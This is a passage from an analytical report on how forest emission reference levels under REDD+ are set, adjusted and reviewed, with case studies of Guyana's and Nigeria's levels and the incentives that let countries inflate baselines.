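The simple average produced too few credits because emissions across the 56 countries were 2.5% higher in 2000–2005 than in the 1990s. For a 10% cut in emissions, that difference removes about a quarter of the credits.

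Huettner and colleagues scored four methods from 1 to 5 on 17 criteria and weighted the scores by importance ratings from 24 policy makers and scientists. The CLUE-S simulation came first with 381 points. A rule that uses half the global clearing rate as a minimum scored 373, and two historical methods scored 335 and 297. The researchers assigned the scores themselves from published case studies and hypothetical examples, so the totals don't measure accuracy. They acknowledge that small changes could reverse the top two places.

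The simulation scored 4 out of 5 for predicting business as usual and 2 for clarity to policy makers, while the simplest historical method scored 2 for prediction and 5 for clarity. Participants from developing countries gave more weight to clarity and national control over data. Those from industrialised countries cared more about accurate prediction because they feared buying credits that didn't represent real emission reductions.

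### Who should choose the model

Griscom and colleagues warn that opportunities for gaming grow as models become more complex and use inputs other than actual emissions. They suggest instead recalculating an average after each crediting period, though the average would still lag behind any trend.

A better compromise may be for the payer to fix one model for all countries in advance and fill in public data and prices later. The 2023 comparison gives this some support. Models fitted separately to each world region were no more accurate than models fitted to the whole world, and their results varied more. Averaging 300 models with randomly chosen sets of drivers also gave more consistent results than using one model with all 12 drivers. So a scheme would apparently lose little accuracy by not letting countries design their own models. The payer would still have to defend the result to a government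 whose level fell for reasons that are hard to trace through 300 regressions.

### Sharing one level among projects

Projections have a second use within countries. Individual forest projects have often set their own baselines, which lets a developer choose a method that produces more credits. Under a newer approach called nesting, the government fixes one level for the whole country or province and divides it among projects. A risk map, drawn in advance, determines how much each project receives. (Baselines from comparison areas, by contrast, depend on clearing observed afterwards.)

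Researchers have tried this in the Democratic Republic of the Congo with a deliberately simple map. They marked forest around each patch cleared between 2000 and 2010 as high risk, with a wider margin around larger patches, and checked the result against clearing from 2010 to 2014. Of the 14 margins they tested, the one they chose as an example captured about 66% of the later clearing. Wider margins captured more, but only by labelling more of the forest as high risk, so the share captured is not enough to determine which map is best.

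The government must then decide how much of the national level to assign to each zone. Suppose a country has a level of 100 Mt and assigns 80 Mt to high-risk forest and 20 Mt to low-risk forest. If carbon per hectare is uniform, a project covering 5% of the high-risk forest receives a baseline of 4 Mt, while one covering 5% of the low-risk forest receives 1 Mt. Moving more to the low-risk zone would reward communities that have long protected their forest, but it would also credit them for avoiding clearing that was unlikely to happen.

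Dividing a fixed total among projects prevents their baselines from adding up to more deforestation than the country expects. If one developer inflates its baseline, the others lose, so they have a reason to object. But dividing the total cannot correct an error in it. If business as usual is actually 60 Mt, the high-risk project's baseline should be 2.4 Mt instead of 4 Mt, however accurate the map is.

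## Upward adjustments for expected future deforestation

A country that has kept most of its forest can earn little if its reference level is a historical average. Suppose two countries each have forests holding the equivalent of 10,000 Mt of carbon dioxide. The first has been clearing quickly and emits an average of 100 Mt a year, while the second emits 5 Mt. If each cuts its emissions by a tenth, a donor paying $5 a tonne gives the first country $50 million a year and the second $2.5 million. Even if the second stopped clearing, it would earn only $25 million a year.

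A country fares worse under a reference level based on its historical average if clearing is about to speed up, because the average is then below business as usual and the country may earn nothing even for a real reduction.

Carbon standards call such countries "high forest, low deforestation" (HFLD) countries. Under a widely used definition from the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American environmental group that supports paying them, forest covers at least half the country and deforestation is slower than the global average. Several payment schemes let these countries add an upward adjustment to their average to allow for clearing they expect in the future.

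### The usual formula

The adjustment is normally a share of the carbon in the standing forest:

reference level = average past emissions + r × forest carbon stock

The World Bank's Carbon Fund caps r at 0.1% a year. For the second country, 0.1% of 10,000 Mt is 10 Mt, so its reference level can rise from 5 Mt to 15 Mt. If its emissions then stay at 5 Mt, the donor pays $50 million a year. That buys 10 Mt of real reductions a year if business as usual was 15 Mt and none if it was 5 Mt, but the donor sees the same emissions either way.

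The formula does not measure the threat to the forest. Two countries with equal carbon stocks have the same maximum adjustment, even if one has a gold rush and the other has no road into its forest. The relative increase is largest where past clearing was lowest. If a country's yearly emissions equal a share d of its carbon stock, the adjustment raises its level by r/d. With r at 0.1%, the increase is 20% for a country that loses 0.5% of its stock a year, 200% for one that loses 0.05%, and 1,000% for one that loses 0.01%.

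### Who qualifies and what they must show

The Carbon Fund normally does not allow a reference level above the historical average. Its Methodological Framework makes an exception for countries with high forest cover and minimal long-term deforestation, if circumstances have changed so that past rates probably understate future ones. The change must have been evident before the reference period ended, and the fund can reject an adjustment that the country has not documented or cannot quantify. The 0.1% is the largest adjustment a country can justify in this way.

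The Green Climate Fund was stricter in its pilot programme. Forests News, published by the forestry research centre CIFOR, describes the fund's scorecard for proposals, which included a method of adjustment for countries that had consistently kept high forest cover and low deforestation. The pilot's rules limited the adjustment to both 0.1% of the carbon stock and 10% of the reference level, and they too required documented and quantified changes in circumstances. The second limit matters most for countries with very low emissions, because 10% of a low reference level allows only a small increase. Papua New Guinea's recalculated level of 42.2 Mt, for example, is only about 3 Mt, or 8%, above its 2009–2013 average.

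Since version 2.0 of TREES, ART has offered a separate HFLD method that also adds a share of the carbon stock to past emissions. In a statement for the UN's aviation body, ART describes the method as an optional way to quantify reductions "from the protection of intact forests". Under ART's general rule, a crediting level cannot rise over time, but the first level can already be well above a country's past emissions.

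In May 2026 the ICVCM withheld its quality label from these credits until ART changes its rules. Among other changes, ART must require participating governments to summarise their new or continuing forest policies and explain how these address the main causes of clearing. This would make it harder to earn credits for doing nothing. But even when a government has sensible policies against illegal mining, people may still not know how much forest the miners would have cleared without them.

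Levels submitted to the UN face none of these caps, because the UN decisions set no limit on adjustments for national circumstances.

### Guyana's level for 2023–2030

Forest covers about 85% of Guyana. From 2009 to 2022 the country cleared between 0.02% and 0.079% of it a year, among the lowest rates in the world. *Guyana's Revised Forest Reference Level 2023–2030* (Government of Guyana, 2024) proposed adding 0.1% of the carbon stock to average emissions in 2018–2022. After reviewers corrected several parts of the accounts, those emissions were 11.0 Mt a year, with 7.5 Mt from deforestation and 3.5 Mt from forest degradation. The adjustment adds 21.7 Mt, which raises the reference level to 32.7 Mt a year, 196% above past emissions, according to the *Report on the technical assessment of the proposed forest reference level* (UNFCCC, 2025).

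About two thirds of Guyana's reference level represents emissions that had not occurred. If the country's emissions stay at 11.0 Mt, it can report a reduction of 21.7 Mt every year.

The original submission gave only qualitative reasons for the adjustment: rising mineral prices could encourage mining, higher demand for timber could increase logging, and rapid economic growth was creating pressure for roads and settlements on forested land. The concern about mining is plausible, since mining caused 74% of deforestation in 2018–2022 and gold brought in 56% of export revenue in 2019.

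When the UN's reviewers asked for more information, Guyana replied that it had used historical data to quantify only some of these relationships. Its main evidence was that the gold price peaked in 2012, within the period 2009–2015, and that deforestation that year was among the highest on record, at 0.079%. According to the UNFCCC report, Guyana applied an adjustment of 0.1% on this basis "to be conservative". Guyana later added a detailed justification to its submission, and the reviewers commended it for doing so.

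The 2012 peak is weak support for an adjustment of this size. One year in which the gold price and clearing were both high suggests a connection, but doesn't show how much clearing a given price would cause. The comparison is also flawed because the 0.079% was all the clearing in an exceptional year, while the 0.1% is added to ordinary emissions.

Guyana's own corrected accounts allow a rough check, since they imply emissions of about 940 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each hectare cleared. If Guyana cleared 0.079% of its forest every year and degradation did not change, its emissions would be about 17 Mt, which would justify an adjustment of about 6 Mt. For emissions to reach 32.7 Mt, clearing would have to rise to about 31,000 hectares a year, nearly four times the 2018–2022 average and more than twice the 2012 rate. The reference level therefore looks more likely to be too high than too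 low, which is the opposite of what "conservative" means in carbon accounting.

The 0.1% figure seems to come from the World Bank's ceiling, which the original submission cites as its basis. The submission is unclear about what the adjustment represents. Its text discusses future pressure on the forest, which would make the adjustment a forecast of emissions. But its summary table lists the 21.7 Mt as annual emission reductions from "sustainable management of forests and conservation", which would make it a reward for keeping the forest. The government writes that it also wanted a level consistent with its first one and compatible with carbon markets, but neither aim helps predict clearing.

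The carbon stock also leaves room for choice. The glossary of the FCPF, the World Bank facility that runs the Carbon Fund, defines the stock as the area of each forest type multiplied by the emissions from clearing a hectare of it. Guyana instead counted all the carbon in its forest, including soil carbon, for a total of about 1,210 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare. Had it used the 940 tonnes per hectare implied by its emissions accounts, the same 0.1% adjustment would have been nearly 5 Mt smaller.

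### The earlier level of 46.3 Mt

Guyana's first reference level, submitted in 2014, was even higher. It used a "combined reference level", a method developed in 2009 and later applied in Guyana's agreement with Norway. The method takes the midpoint between a country's own deforestation rate and the average rate for developing countries, and applies it to the country's carbon stock. Guyana's rate was 0.03% a year and the average was 0.52%, so the midpoint was about 0.275%, roughly nine times Guyana's own rate.

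| | 2014 submission | 2025 level |
|---|---|---|
| Reference period | 2001–2012 | 2018–2022 |
| Average past emissions | 9.4 Mt | 11.0 Mt |
| Upward adjustment | 36.9 Mt | 21.7 Mt |
| Reference level | 46.3 Mt | 32.7 Mt |
| Level compared with past emissions | 4.9 times | 3.0 times |

The two levels cover somewhat different activities and carbon stores, so the table is only a rough comparison. Still, the adjustment fell by 15 Mt while measured past emissions rose.

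Under the combined method, other countries' deforestation determined almost all of Guyana's level. If farmers in Indonesia or Bolivia had cleared more forest in the years used for the average, Guyana's level would have been higher, whether or not anything threatened its own forest. UNFCCC's *Technical report on the technical analysis of the technical annex* (2025) describes the method as an interim approach with no clear link to Guyana's circumstances. Guyana's emissions in 2013–2022 averaged 35.1 Mt a year below this level, but 1.8 Mt a year above its average emissions in the reference period.

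Guyana's policies may still have reduced emissions even though emissions rose, because they might have risen further without the policies. But for the reduction to be 35.1 Mt, emissions without the policies would have had to be almost five times their earlier average for ten years.

The total for a reference level doesn't show how much of it rests on expected future deforestation. In 2025, the heavily forested Republic of the Congo lowered its level to just under 31.7 Mt a year, close to Guyana's 32.7 Mt, according to Carbon Pulse's *Congo lowers forest emissions baseline in revised plan for REDD+ payments* (2025). A country can reach a level of this size because it emitted that much in the past or because it predicts that it will, so a buyer needs to see the two parts separately.

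### The case for an adjustment

Supporters of upward adjustments consider reference levels based on historical averages unfair because they tie a country's payments to how much forest it used to destroy. EDF argues that such levels also create a perverse incentive, because a country might gain by clearing forest first and seeking payment later.

When payments reduce clearing in one country, demand for timber, gold or farmland may also shift to another, which carbon standards call leakage. Countries with large intact forests are likely destinations. If they can't earn anything by keeping those forests standing, a scheme may move some deforestation rather than prevent it.

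These arguments depend on low deforestation being temporary, and some evidence suggests it often is. EDF counts six countries that lost HFLD status between 2010 and 2019. The Carbon Pulse opinion piece *Scale high integrity forest carbon markets* cites projections that HFLD areas as a whole will lose forest faster in 2020–2038 than in the past. The projections give 72 of these areas a more than two-thirds chance of high deforestation.

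Neither number supports a particular adjustment. Under EDF's definition, a country can lose its status because the global average fell, even if its own clearing did not rise. And clearing could increase somewhere in a large group of countries, as projected, without tripling in Guyana.

### The difficulty of proving a threat

A government knows far more than a donor about the threats to its forest. It knows, for example, which roads it plans to build and which companies have asked for mining rights. It also controls part of the threat. About half of Guyana's state forest has not been allocated for commercial use, and the government's future decisions will largely determine how much of it loggers can use.

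Later emissions rarely settle whether the predicted threat to forests was real. In its original submission, Guyana reports that emissions fell from 17.2 Mt in 2019 to 10.7 Mt in 2022, during rapid economic growth. This could mean that growth was not the threat it seemed to be. The government instead credits its forest management, which it says builds on payments from Norway, and warns that emissions could rise if those efforts stop. The figures fit both explanations, and if clearing had increased, the government could have cited that as proof of the threat.

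*Questioning emissions-based approaches for the definition of REDD+ deforestation baselines* (Dezécache, Salles and Hérault, 2018) compared deforestation scenarios for the Guiana Shield, the region of northern South America that includes Guyana. The scenarios ranged from simple assumptions about past deforestation to a model based on social and economic conditions. The most common methods predicted huge increases in clearing, which the researchers considered unlikely given the region's economy. They also concluded that payments under most of the scenarios would probably not cover the full cost of avoiding deforestation, including lost development. A reference level can therefore greatly overstate future deforestation and still bring in too little money to make protection worthwhile.

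That finding weakens the case for using the reference level to address unfairness. Donors could instead pay Guyana a fixed sum for each year that clearing stays low, without claiming that the money had prevented 21.7 Mt of emissions. This would not suit a company that needs credits to offset its own emissions, but that company has the most reason to avoid credits based on an unproven threat of deforestation.

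Where a threat seems credible, a scheme could use the end-of-period price adjustment that Angelsen and colleagues suggest. This would suit Guyana, whose argument rests heavily on the price of gold, because that price is public and Guyana is too small to control it. The scheme would first need to estimate how much clearing rises with the gold price, using better evidence than the 2012 peak.

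## How a country can raise its reference level before it is fixed

A country may be able to raise its reference level even if it cannot point to any future threat to its forest. Schneider, Conway and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Crediting Forest-related Mitigation under International Carbon Market Mechanisms* that levels built on historical data may be more cautious than forecasts and depend less on assumptions. But somebody still has to decide which years, land and carbon to include. And until the reference period ends, people can change the data by clearing more forest.

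With a reference level of 84 Mt, the average of its last five years, the example country earns $600 million over the five-year crediting period. Each of these changes would add to that:

| Change | Extra payment over five years |
|---|---|
| Average years 2–6 instead of years 6–10 | $850 million |
| Leave out logging emissions that are 10 Mt a year higher in the crediting period than in the reference period | $250 million |
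| Raise the estimate of carbon per hectare by 10% | $60 million |
| Emit an extra 10 Mt during the reference period | $50 million |
| Emit 10 Mt during the reference period instead of the crediting period | $100 million |

Only the last two involve any change in the forest, and none requires the country to falsify its data.

### Choosing the years

The example country's emissions were highest in years 2 to 6, averaging 118 Mt. A scheme can stop the country from choosing those years as its reference period by requiring a period of fixed length that ends just before crediting begins. But the country can still choose when to join, and if it had joined at the end of year 6, the same rule would have given it a reference level of 118 Mt.

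Governments may know why deforestation was high in certain years. *Electoral Deforestation Cycles* (2025), a working paper by Eliot Carlson and Luke Sanford from the Sanford Lab at Yale, combined satellite data on deforestation with legislative election results and found the most clearing in competitive districts during close national elections. If a country votes every four years, a five-year reference period can contain one election or two, depending on when it starts. A government could choose a period with two and still truthfully describe its reference level as a recent five-year average.

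A country can also backdate the start of its mitigation. Suppose the example country says that its forest policy began in year 7. Its reference period then ends in year 6, and it can claim credit for the fall in emissions over years 7 to 10, before it had an agreement with any donor. Against a reference level of 118 Mt, it would receive credit for 162 Mt of reductions over those four years, worth $810 million. The draft of TREES 3.0 would have allowed backdating of this length.

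Backdating is hard to rule out entirely, because a government may really have acted early. But a government whose emissions fell because crop prices collapsed can also claim that it acted early, and it already knows how much that claim is worth.

### Choosing what to count

A country's accounts add up several sources of emissions, such as clearing for farms, logging and fire. If a country earns credits for its total reduction, the payment is the sum of the changes in each source that it counts:

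payment = price × Σ (reference emissions − crediting emissions)

A source adds to the payment only if its emissions fall, so a country gains by including sources whose emissions it expects to fall and leaving out those whose emissions it expects to rise.

Suppose the example country's 84 Mt covers deforestation only, and selective logging emits another 20 Mt a year. A crackdown on clearing cuts deforestation emissions to 60 Mt but pushes timber companies towards selective logging, whose emissions rise to 30 Mt. If the country counts both activities, its reference level is 104 Mt, its later emissions are 90 Mt, and the donor pays for 14 Mt. If it leaves logging out, the donor pays for 24 Mt. The country earns more with the lower reference level, so a reviewer who checks only whether a level looks high would miss the problem.

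The definition of forest has a similar effect. If land counts as forest when trees cover at least 30% of it, thinning a wood from 40% cover to 20% is deforestation. With a threshold of 10%, the same thinning is forest degradation, which a country that reports only deforestation leaves out. The definition also determines whether open woodland and savannah count as forest. A government that expects farmers to move from dense forest into savannah would benefit from a definition that excludes savannah, because clearing it would not count as deforestation.

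A country can also choose which carbon stores, called pools in the UN decisions, to count. Draining and clearing a peat swamp releases large amounts of carbon from the soil. If farmers move from ordinary soils to peat, emissions can rise even as the cleared area shrinks, but accounts that omit soil carbon would show them falling.

Countries often have an honest reason for these omissions, since measuring soil carbon or light logging is expensive, so strategic omissions are hard to identify. A payer could instead ask whether emissions from the omitted source are likely to rise, which matters more for the payment than the country's motive.

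### Choosing the carbon per hectare

A 10% higher estimate of carbon per hectare raises the payment by only 10% if the country uses it for both the reference period and the crediting period. The country gains more if it lowers the estimate between the two. If the example country keeps its level of 84 Mt but switches to a 10% lower estimate for the crediting period, its measured emissions fall from 60 Mt to 54 Mt. It earns an extra $150 million over five years, although deforestation has not changed. A scheme can prevent this by recalculating the reference level whenever a country revises its estimate.

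The UNFCCC's 2026 technical assessment of Nigeria shows how many small decisions go into such an estimate. Nigeria measured the carbon in leaf litter at sample plots, but only eight of these were in one of its savannah zones. It explained that there were so few because wildfires had often left no litter to collect. The reviewers pointed out that a plot without litter should count as zero instead of being left out. If two plots in ten have no litter, for example, leaving them out makes the average 25% too high.

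A country also decides how much carbon to assume the land holds after the forest is cleared. Nigeria subtracted the carbon in the crops or grass that replace the forest, and assumed that settlements, water and other land hold none. A country that assumed zero for farmland too would report higher emissions for every hectare of forest cleared for farming.

Nigeria took its figures for carbon loss in degraded forest from a study that was still unpublished when the country submitted its reference level. It first assumed that selective logging removes 12.7% of a forest's carbon and fire 44.1%. During the review, it adopted 17.4% and 48.0% from a later version of the study. ESA's *Improved reporting needed on forest carbon emissions*, which summarises what appears to be the same research, gives 34% for selective logging in tropical moist forests. The two logging figures, 17.4% and 34%, may refer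 to different regions or forest types, but a country that could choose between them could nearly double its estimated logging emissions. In Nigeria's case, though, all the corrections during the review, most of them to degradation, raised the total level by less than 0.4%.

### Clearing more while the level is still open

The remaining way to raise an average is to emit more during the years that it covers. With a reference period of n years, one extra tonne raises the average by 1/n of a tonne. That higher average applies in each of the m years of the crediting period, so the country gains

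m × (1/n) = m/n credited tonnes

If the reference and crediting periods are both five years, each extra tonne emitted during the reference period earns the country one credit. If the reference period is ten years instead, each extra tonne earns half a credit. These figures hold if the country's emissions stay below its reference level throughout the crediting period and the extra clearing does not affect later emissions.

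At $5 a tonne and the Amazon Fund's figure of 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare, clearing an extra hectare earns the government $1,835 under the five-and-five rule and about $918 under ten and five. The money arrives later, on average five years after the clearing under the five-and-five rule. If the government discounts future income at 10% a year, the $1,835 is worth about $1,140 at the time of clearing. The government also loses any value it got from the standing forest, and it risks losing the agreement if the donor finds out.

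Moving clearing forward in time pays better than adding to it. Suppose a landowner would have cleared a hectare in the first year of crediting and instead clears it a year earlier, in the last year of the reference period. The reference level rises as before, and emissions in the crediting period also fall. Each tonne moved then earns

1 + m/n credits

or two under the five-and-five rule and one and a half under ten and five. The atmosphere receives the same carbon slightly sooner. The government would not have to clear anything itself, since it could simply wait until the reference period ended before starting a planned enforcement campaign.

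Trend lines can make this incentive much stronger. When a scheme fits a straight line to five years of emissions and extends it for another five, an extra tonne in the final reference year steepens the line and adds six credited tonnes over the crediting period. It would add only one if the scheme used an average. An extra tonne in the first reference year lowers the total by four. If the line is fitted to ten years instead, an extra tonne in the final year still adds about two and a half credited tonnes. A payer that allows a trend line therefore has particular reason to examine the last year or two of data.

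### Why updating the level weakens the reward for cutting emissions

After the first crediting period, the incentive changes because a country that has cut its emissions may face a stricter reference level. Economists call the resulting loss of effort the ratchet effect.

Suppose that the reference and crediting periods both last five years and that each crediting period becomes the next reference period. If a country emits one tonne less in a single year, it gains one credit. In the next period its reference level is a fifth of a tonne lower in each of five years, so it loses one credit. A lasting cut is different. If the country emits one tonne less every year from the start of crediting, it earns five credits in the first period. It earns none after that, because both its reference level and its emissions are one tonne lower. With a ten-year reference period, the new level takes longer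 to catch up:

| Credits earned or lost | First period | Second period | Third period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off cut of 1 tonne, 5 and 5 years | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting cut of 1 tonne a year, 5 and 5 years | +5 | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| One-off cut of 1 tonne, 10 and 5 years | +1 | −½ | −½ | 0 |
| Lasting cut of 1 tonne a year, 10 and 5 years | +5 | +2½ | 0 | +7½ |

A one-off cut thus earns no credits overall, but the country gets the money sooner. At a discount rate of 10% a year, gaining a credit now and losing it five years later is worth 38% of a credit. A lasting cut keeps its credits, but the government may have to pay for patrols and compensate farmers every year, while the payments it receives for credits stop after five or ten years. If it then stops protecting the forest and emissions rise, the simple payment formula does not require it to return the money.

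That last feature creates another way to profit. Suppose a country's emissions alternate between 100 Mt a year for five years and 60 Mt a year for the next five. In each low period it earns credits for 40 Mt a year against the level set by the high period. In each high period it earns nothing and owes nothing. It could collect $1 billion every ten years without reducing its average emissions. Few governments could control deforestation that precisely, but dry years and crop prices could produce a weaker version of this pattern without any plan. ART's rule that a crediting level cannot rise over time would stop these repeated payments, because the level would stay at 60 Mt after the first low period.

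### Evidence that people respond to these incentives

Factories have responded to a similar incentive. HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, is a waste product of making a refrigerant. Under UN carbon-trading rules, factories could earn credits by destroying the gas instead of releasing it, and some produced more of it to earn more credits. *A price on warming with a supply chain directed market* (2020) lists this kind of scheme alongside threatening to clear a forest to get paid.

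The HFC-23 case is good evidence that companies will create pollution when they can profit from removing it, but weaker evidence about how governments treat forests. A factory controlled its own waste and earned credits soon after producing more of it. A government has only partial control over clearing, waits years for the extra payment, and loses forest that may be valuable for other reasons.

The most direct test for forests is Alberto Garcia and Luke Sanford's *Strategic behavior in jurisdictional REDD+* (2026). They examined how existing rules set reference levels, and whether governments could predict when those rules would give them credits without any new policy. Their satellite data covered forest change in every country, state and province eligible for jurisdictional schemes in the voluntary carbon market.

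Two simple measures predicted more than 30% of the errors in reference levels. If governments used such measures to decide whether to join, they could generate millions of credits for reductions that would have happened anyway. The rules favour places where deforestation is already falling and discourage those where it is rising. But Garcia and Sanford found no systematic evidence that governments had exploited this so far.

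This is reassuring about past behaviour but less so about the rules. Buyers have committed more than $3 billion to credits under ART's standard, so governments have more reason to study the incentives than when the schemes were new.

The study did find a pattern that looks like early clearing. In about half of the places that had joined, deforestation rose significantly but temporarily just before crediting began. The earlier manuscript, from December 2025, gave the share as about one third and described the increase as near the start of the crediting period. Garcia and Sanford suspect that private landowners cleared land because they expected restrictions once their government joined.

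If this is right, reference levels can become inflated even when governments are honest. The landowners want farmland, not credits, but by clearing early they raise the average and leave less clearing for the crediting period. Under a five-and-five rule, each tonne of emissions shifted in this way earns two credits.

Other explanations are possible. A sudden rise in deforestation may itself persuade a government to join and seek help, and clearing might then fall back whatever the government did. An election or a drought could also cause a temporary increase. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know when landowners learned of the coming restrictions and whether clearing rose most on the land the restrictions would cover.

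East Kalimantan, an Indonesian province with one of the first subnational programmes to receive results-based payments, shows no clear sign of early clearing. *Who gets credit for reduced deforestation?* (Chervier, Nofyanza and colleagues, 2026) estimated what deforestation and forest degradation would have been without the programme, both in a two-year period when people might have anticipated it and in the crediting years from 2019 to 2024. It found no statistically significant effect. One province cannot rule out early clearing elsewhere, and a test of this kind could miss a modest increase, but the result is a reason not to assume that every programme sets off a rush to clear.

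### Nigeria's increase from 32.4 Mt to 58.6 Mt

At first glance, Nigeria's latest submission seems to make full use of the available choices. The reference level Nigeria submitted to the UN in 2019 covered 2006–2016 and was 32.4 Mt a year. The level it submitted in 2026 covers 2017–2021 and, after small corrections, is 58.6 Mt a year. The new level is 81% higher, and its reference period is less than half as long.

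According to the UNFCCC's assessment, Nigeria made several changes at once. It added forest degradation, as reviewers of the earlier level had asked, but degradation contributes only 0.38 to 1.67 Mt a year, or at most about 6% of the increase. Nigeria also began to count carbon in litter when forest is cleared. More importantly, it changed how it measures clearing. For the earlier level, interpreters examined satellite images of 1,215 sample sites and classified each by majority agreement, which the reviewers think may have led Nigeria to underestimate deforestation. The new survey used 7,419 sites on a regular grid.

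Some of the increase may therefore be clearing that the earlier survey missed, and some may be a real rise in deforestation after 2016. The two totals are not enough to separate these effects. If the new method does detect more clearing, keeping the old level would also have been wrong, because emissions measured with the new method would have exceeded it even if the rate of deforestation had stayed the same.

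The shorter period also has an ordinary explanation. Nigeria told the reviewers that it chose 2017–2021 to meet the requirements of the Green Climate Fund and ART, and to measure the effects of a national REDD+ strategy launched in 2021. Oscar Garcia's *Introduction to REDD+ Results Based Payments* (2025), a presentation by a Green Climate Fund director, confirms that the fund requires a reference period no more than five years before the start of the results and accepts only results from 2018 to 2022. Of those years, only 2022 falls after Nigeria's reference period. The fund also limits each country's request to 15 Mt at $8 a tonne, or $120 million. Without a limit, the 26.2 Mt increase in Nigeria's level would be worth about $210 million a year at that price, so the cap removes much of the potential gain from a very high level.

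Other choices made the level lower. Nigeria left out soil carbon. Its national greenhouse gas inventory puts net emissions from forest land at 305 to 336 Mt a year, five to six times the reference level, but the inventory uses different data and combines forest with woodland, whereas the reference level excludes savannah woodland with too few or too short trees. The degradation estimate also looks too low. It relies on only 14 sample sites, and the area it covers is far too small to have supplied the wood harvest that Nigeria reports elsewhere. A government seeking the highest possible level would probably not have made these choices, although the logging example shows that a lower level does not always mean a lower payment.

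Nigeria's survey collected data up to 2024, although the reference period ends in 2021. Nigeria explained that the survey served several purposes and that it used only the data up to 2021 for the reference level. Still, before submitting the level in January 2026, it could have estimated emissions for the first three years after the reference period and seen whether this choice of years would produce credits. There is no evidence here that it did so. Applying the new survey method to 2006–2016 would show how much of the 26.2 Mt increase came from better measurement and how much from more clearing.

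## How the UN assesses a submitted reference level

Before Nigeria and Guyana could use their latest reference levels to seek payment, UN-appointed experts had to examine the levels in a technical assessment. The procedure comes from decision 13/CP.19 of the 2013 Warsaw conference. The text that negotiators sent to the conference for adoption, UNFCCC's *Methodological guidance for activities relating to reducing emissions from deforestation* (2013), gives the reviewers two tasks. They assess how far the country's information follows the 2011 guidelines, and they offer "a facilitative, non-intrusive, technical exchange of information" to help the country build this level and later ones. Neither task includes rejecting a level.

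### From submission to published report

After a country submits a reference level, the UN climate secretariat picks two land-use experts from a roster of government nominees, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They serve in a personal capacity, and neither can be a national of the country under review or receive money from it. Guyana's reviewers came from Ghana and the Netherlands, and Nigeria's came from Guinea-Bissau and Australia.

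The reviewers receive the documents at least eight weeks before a one-week session in Bonn, which the decision schedules once a year. UNFCCC held the 2026 session from 23 to 27 March. The two most recent cases ran as follows:

| Step | Timing under the decision | Guyana | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country submits its level | At least 10 weeks before the session | 18 December 2024 | 9 January 2026 |
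| Session | Once a year | 24–28 March 2025 | 23–27 March 2026 |
| Country answers questions and may change its level | Up to 8 weeks after the last questions | 1 June 2025 | 30 May 2026 |
| Final report | Up to 32 weeks after the session if the level changed | 24 November 2025 | 8 September 2026 |

Most of the exchange happens in writing. The reviewers can raise issues before the session and ask further questions up to a week after it. They consider any revised level the country submits in response, then write a draft report. The country has 12 weeks to comment on the draft, and the final report must incorporate its response. The secretariat then publishes the report, which contains what the decision calls an "assessed" reference level.

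### What reviewers check and what they cannot do

The decision lists the points that the reviewers cover:

- whether the level is consistent with the national greenhouse gas inventory, the account of all its emissions that a country reports to the UN
- how the country used historical data
- how transparent, complete, consistent and accurate its information is, where "complete" means that an outsider could reconstruct the level
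- which carbon pools, gases and activities it counted, and why it left out others
- how it defined forest, and why that definition differs from any it uses elsewhere
- whether it described relevant policies, changes from earlier levels and any assumptions about future policy
- whether the final number fits the information behind it

The decision does not let reviewers reject a reference level. They can ask a country to explain or correct something, but the country "may modify" its level and does not have to. They can also name areas for future technical improvement, but the decision sets no deadline or penalty for these. It explicitly requires reviewers to "refrain from making any judgment on domestic policies" that a country took into account when it built the level.

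The decision also does not require reviewers to assess whether emissions would have reached the reference level without payment. It does not forbid them to doubt a forecast, but "accurate" in the list refers to the information a country provides, such as its data, methods and assumptions. Reviewers check whether the country included assumptions about future policy, but the list does not require them to assess how likely those assumptions are. If a government justifies a high level by the roads it plans to build, a reviewer who replies that it will probably never build them comes close to judging domestic policy.

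Assessment therefore means that two outsiders have traced a level back to its data as far as they could, but not that they have certified it as an estimate of business as usual.

### Errors the reviewers found in Guyana's accounts

Tracing a reference level back to its data can still change it greatly. Guyana originally proposed a single level of 141.9 Mt a year. UNFCCC explains that the country had added together its emissions, its upward adjustment and the carbon dioxide its standing forests remove from the air. The removals should have carried a minus sign. After the review, Guyana reported two separate figures, 32.7 Mt for emissions and −68.1 Mt for removals.

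Guyana originally estimated removals at 106.5 Mt a year. If it had used the wrong sign for them in the reference level and the right one in its later results, the difference would have been 213 Mt a year, worth over $1 billion at $5 a tonne. If it had made the same mistake in both, most of the error would have cancelled out, but faster forest growth would have counted as higher emissions. The reviewers caught the error first, though a buyer would probably have noticed that 141.9 Mt was odd for a country with so little deforestation.

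They also found that Guyana had overestimated the removals themselves. For much of its forest, the country assumed growth of 2.34 tonnes of carbon per hectare a year, a figure from unlogged plots that doesn't account for tree deaths. Including those deaths reduces it to 1.02 tonnes. This correction and related changes lowered the estimate from 106.5 to 68.1 Mt.

Another correction concerned Guyana's assumption that soil releases all the carbon it will lose in the year of clearing. The standard international method spreads the loss over 20 years. The change lowered the estimate of average soil emissions from 67.0 to 4.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per hectare a year. On the roughly 8,000 hectares that Guyana reported clearing each year, this reduces estimated annual emissions by about 0.5 Mt.

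The reviewers looked for underestimates too. They noticed that Guyana had treated the soil in mines like the soil under crops, which made emissions from mining look too low, and Guyana corrected this as well. They also questioned whether it had counted some land twice, first as degraded forest around a mine and later as deforestation. Guyana responded by cutting its estimate of deforestation from 9,535 to 8,002 hectares a year. The reviewers thought this cut was too large, because clearing degraded forest still releases its remaining carbon. They recommended counting such land with a lower emission factor in future, but the 8,002 hectares stayed in the accounts.

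Few donors could do this work themselves. The reviewers had the country's maps, calculations and annual monitoring reports, and could question the people who had produced them. They calculated from those reports, for example, that Durham University's independent estimate of clearing averaged 19% less than the government's original figure.

### Problems the reviewers left in place

Guyana's upward adjustment of 21.7 Mt a year is more than 40 times the effect of the soil correction. Yet the reviewers classed the soil error as a question of accuracy and the adjustment as one of transparency, and they raised no further objection to the adjustment once Guyana had explained it more fully. Their report recommends five future improvements, such as better data on the density of each kind of timber, but none concerns the adjustment.

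The reviewers were following the rules. A draft of the 2011 decision on reference levels, published by the UNFCCC, invites countries that adjust their levels to include "details on how the national circumstances were considered", but it sets no standard of proof. Reviewers can ask for a better explanation, which Guyana gave.

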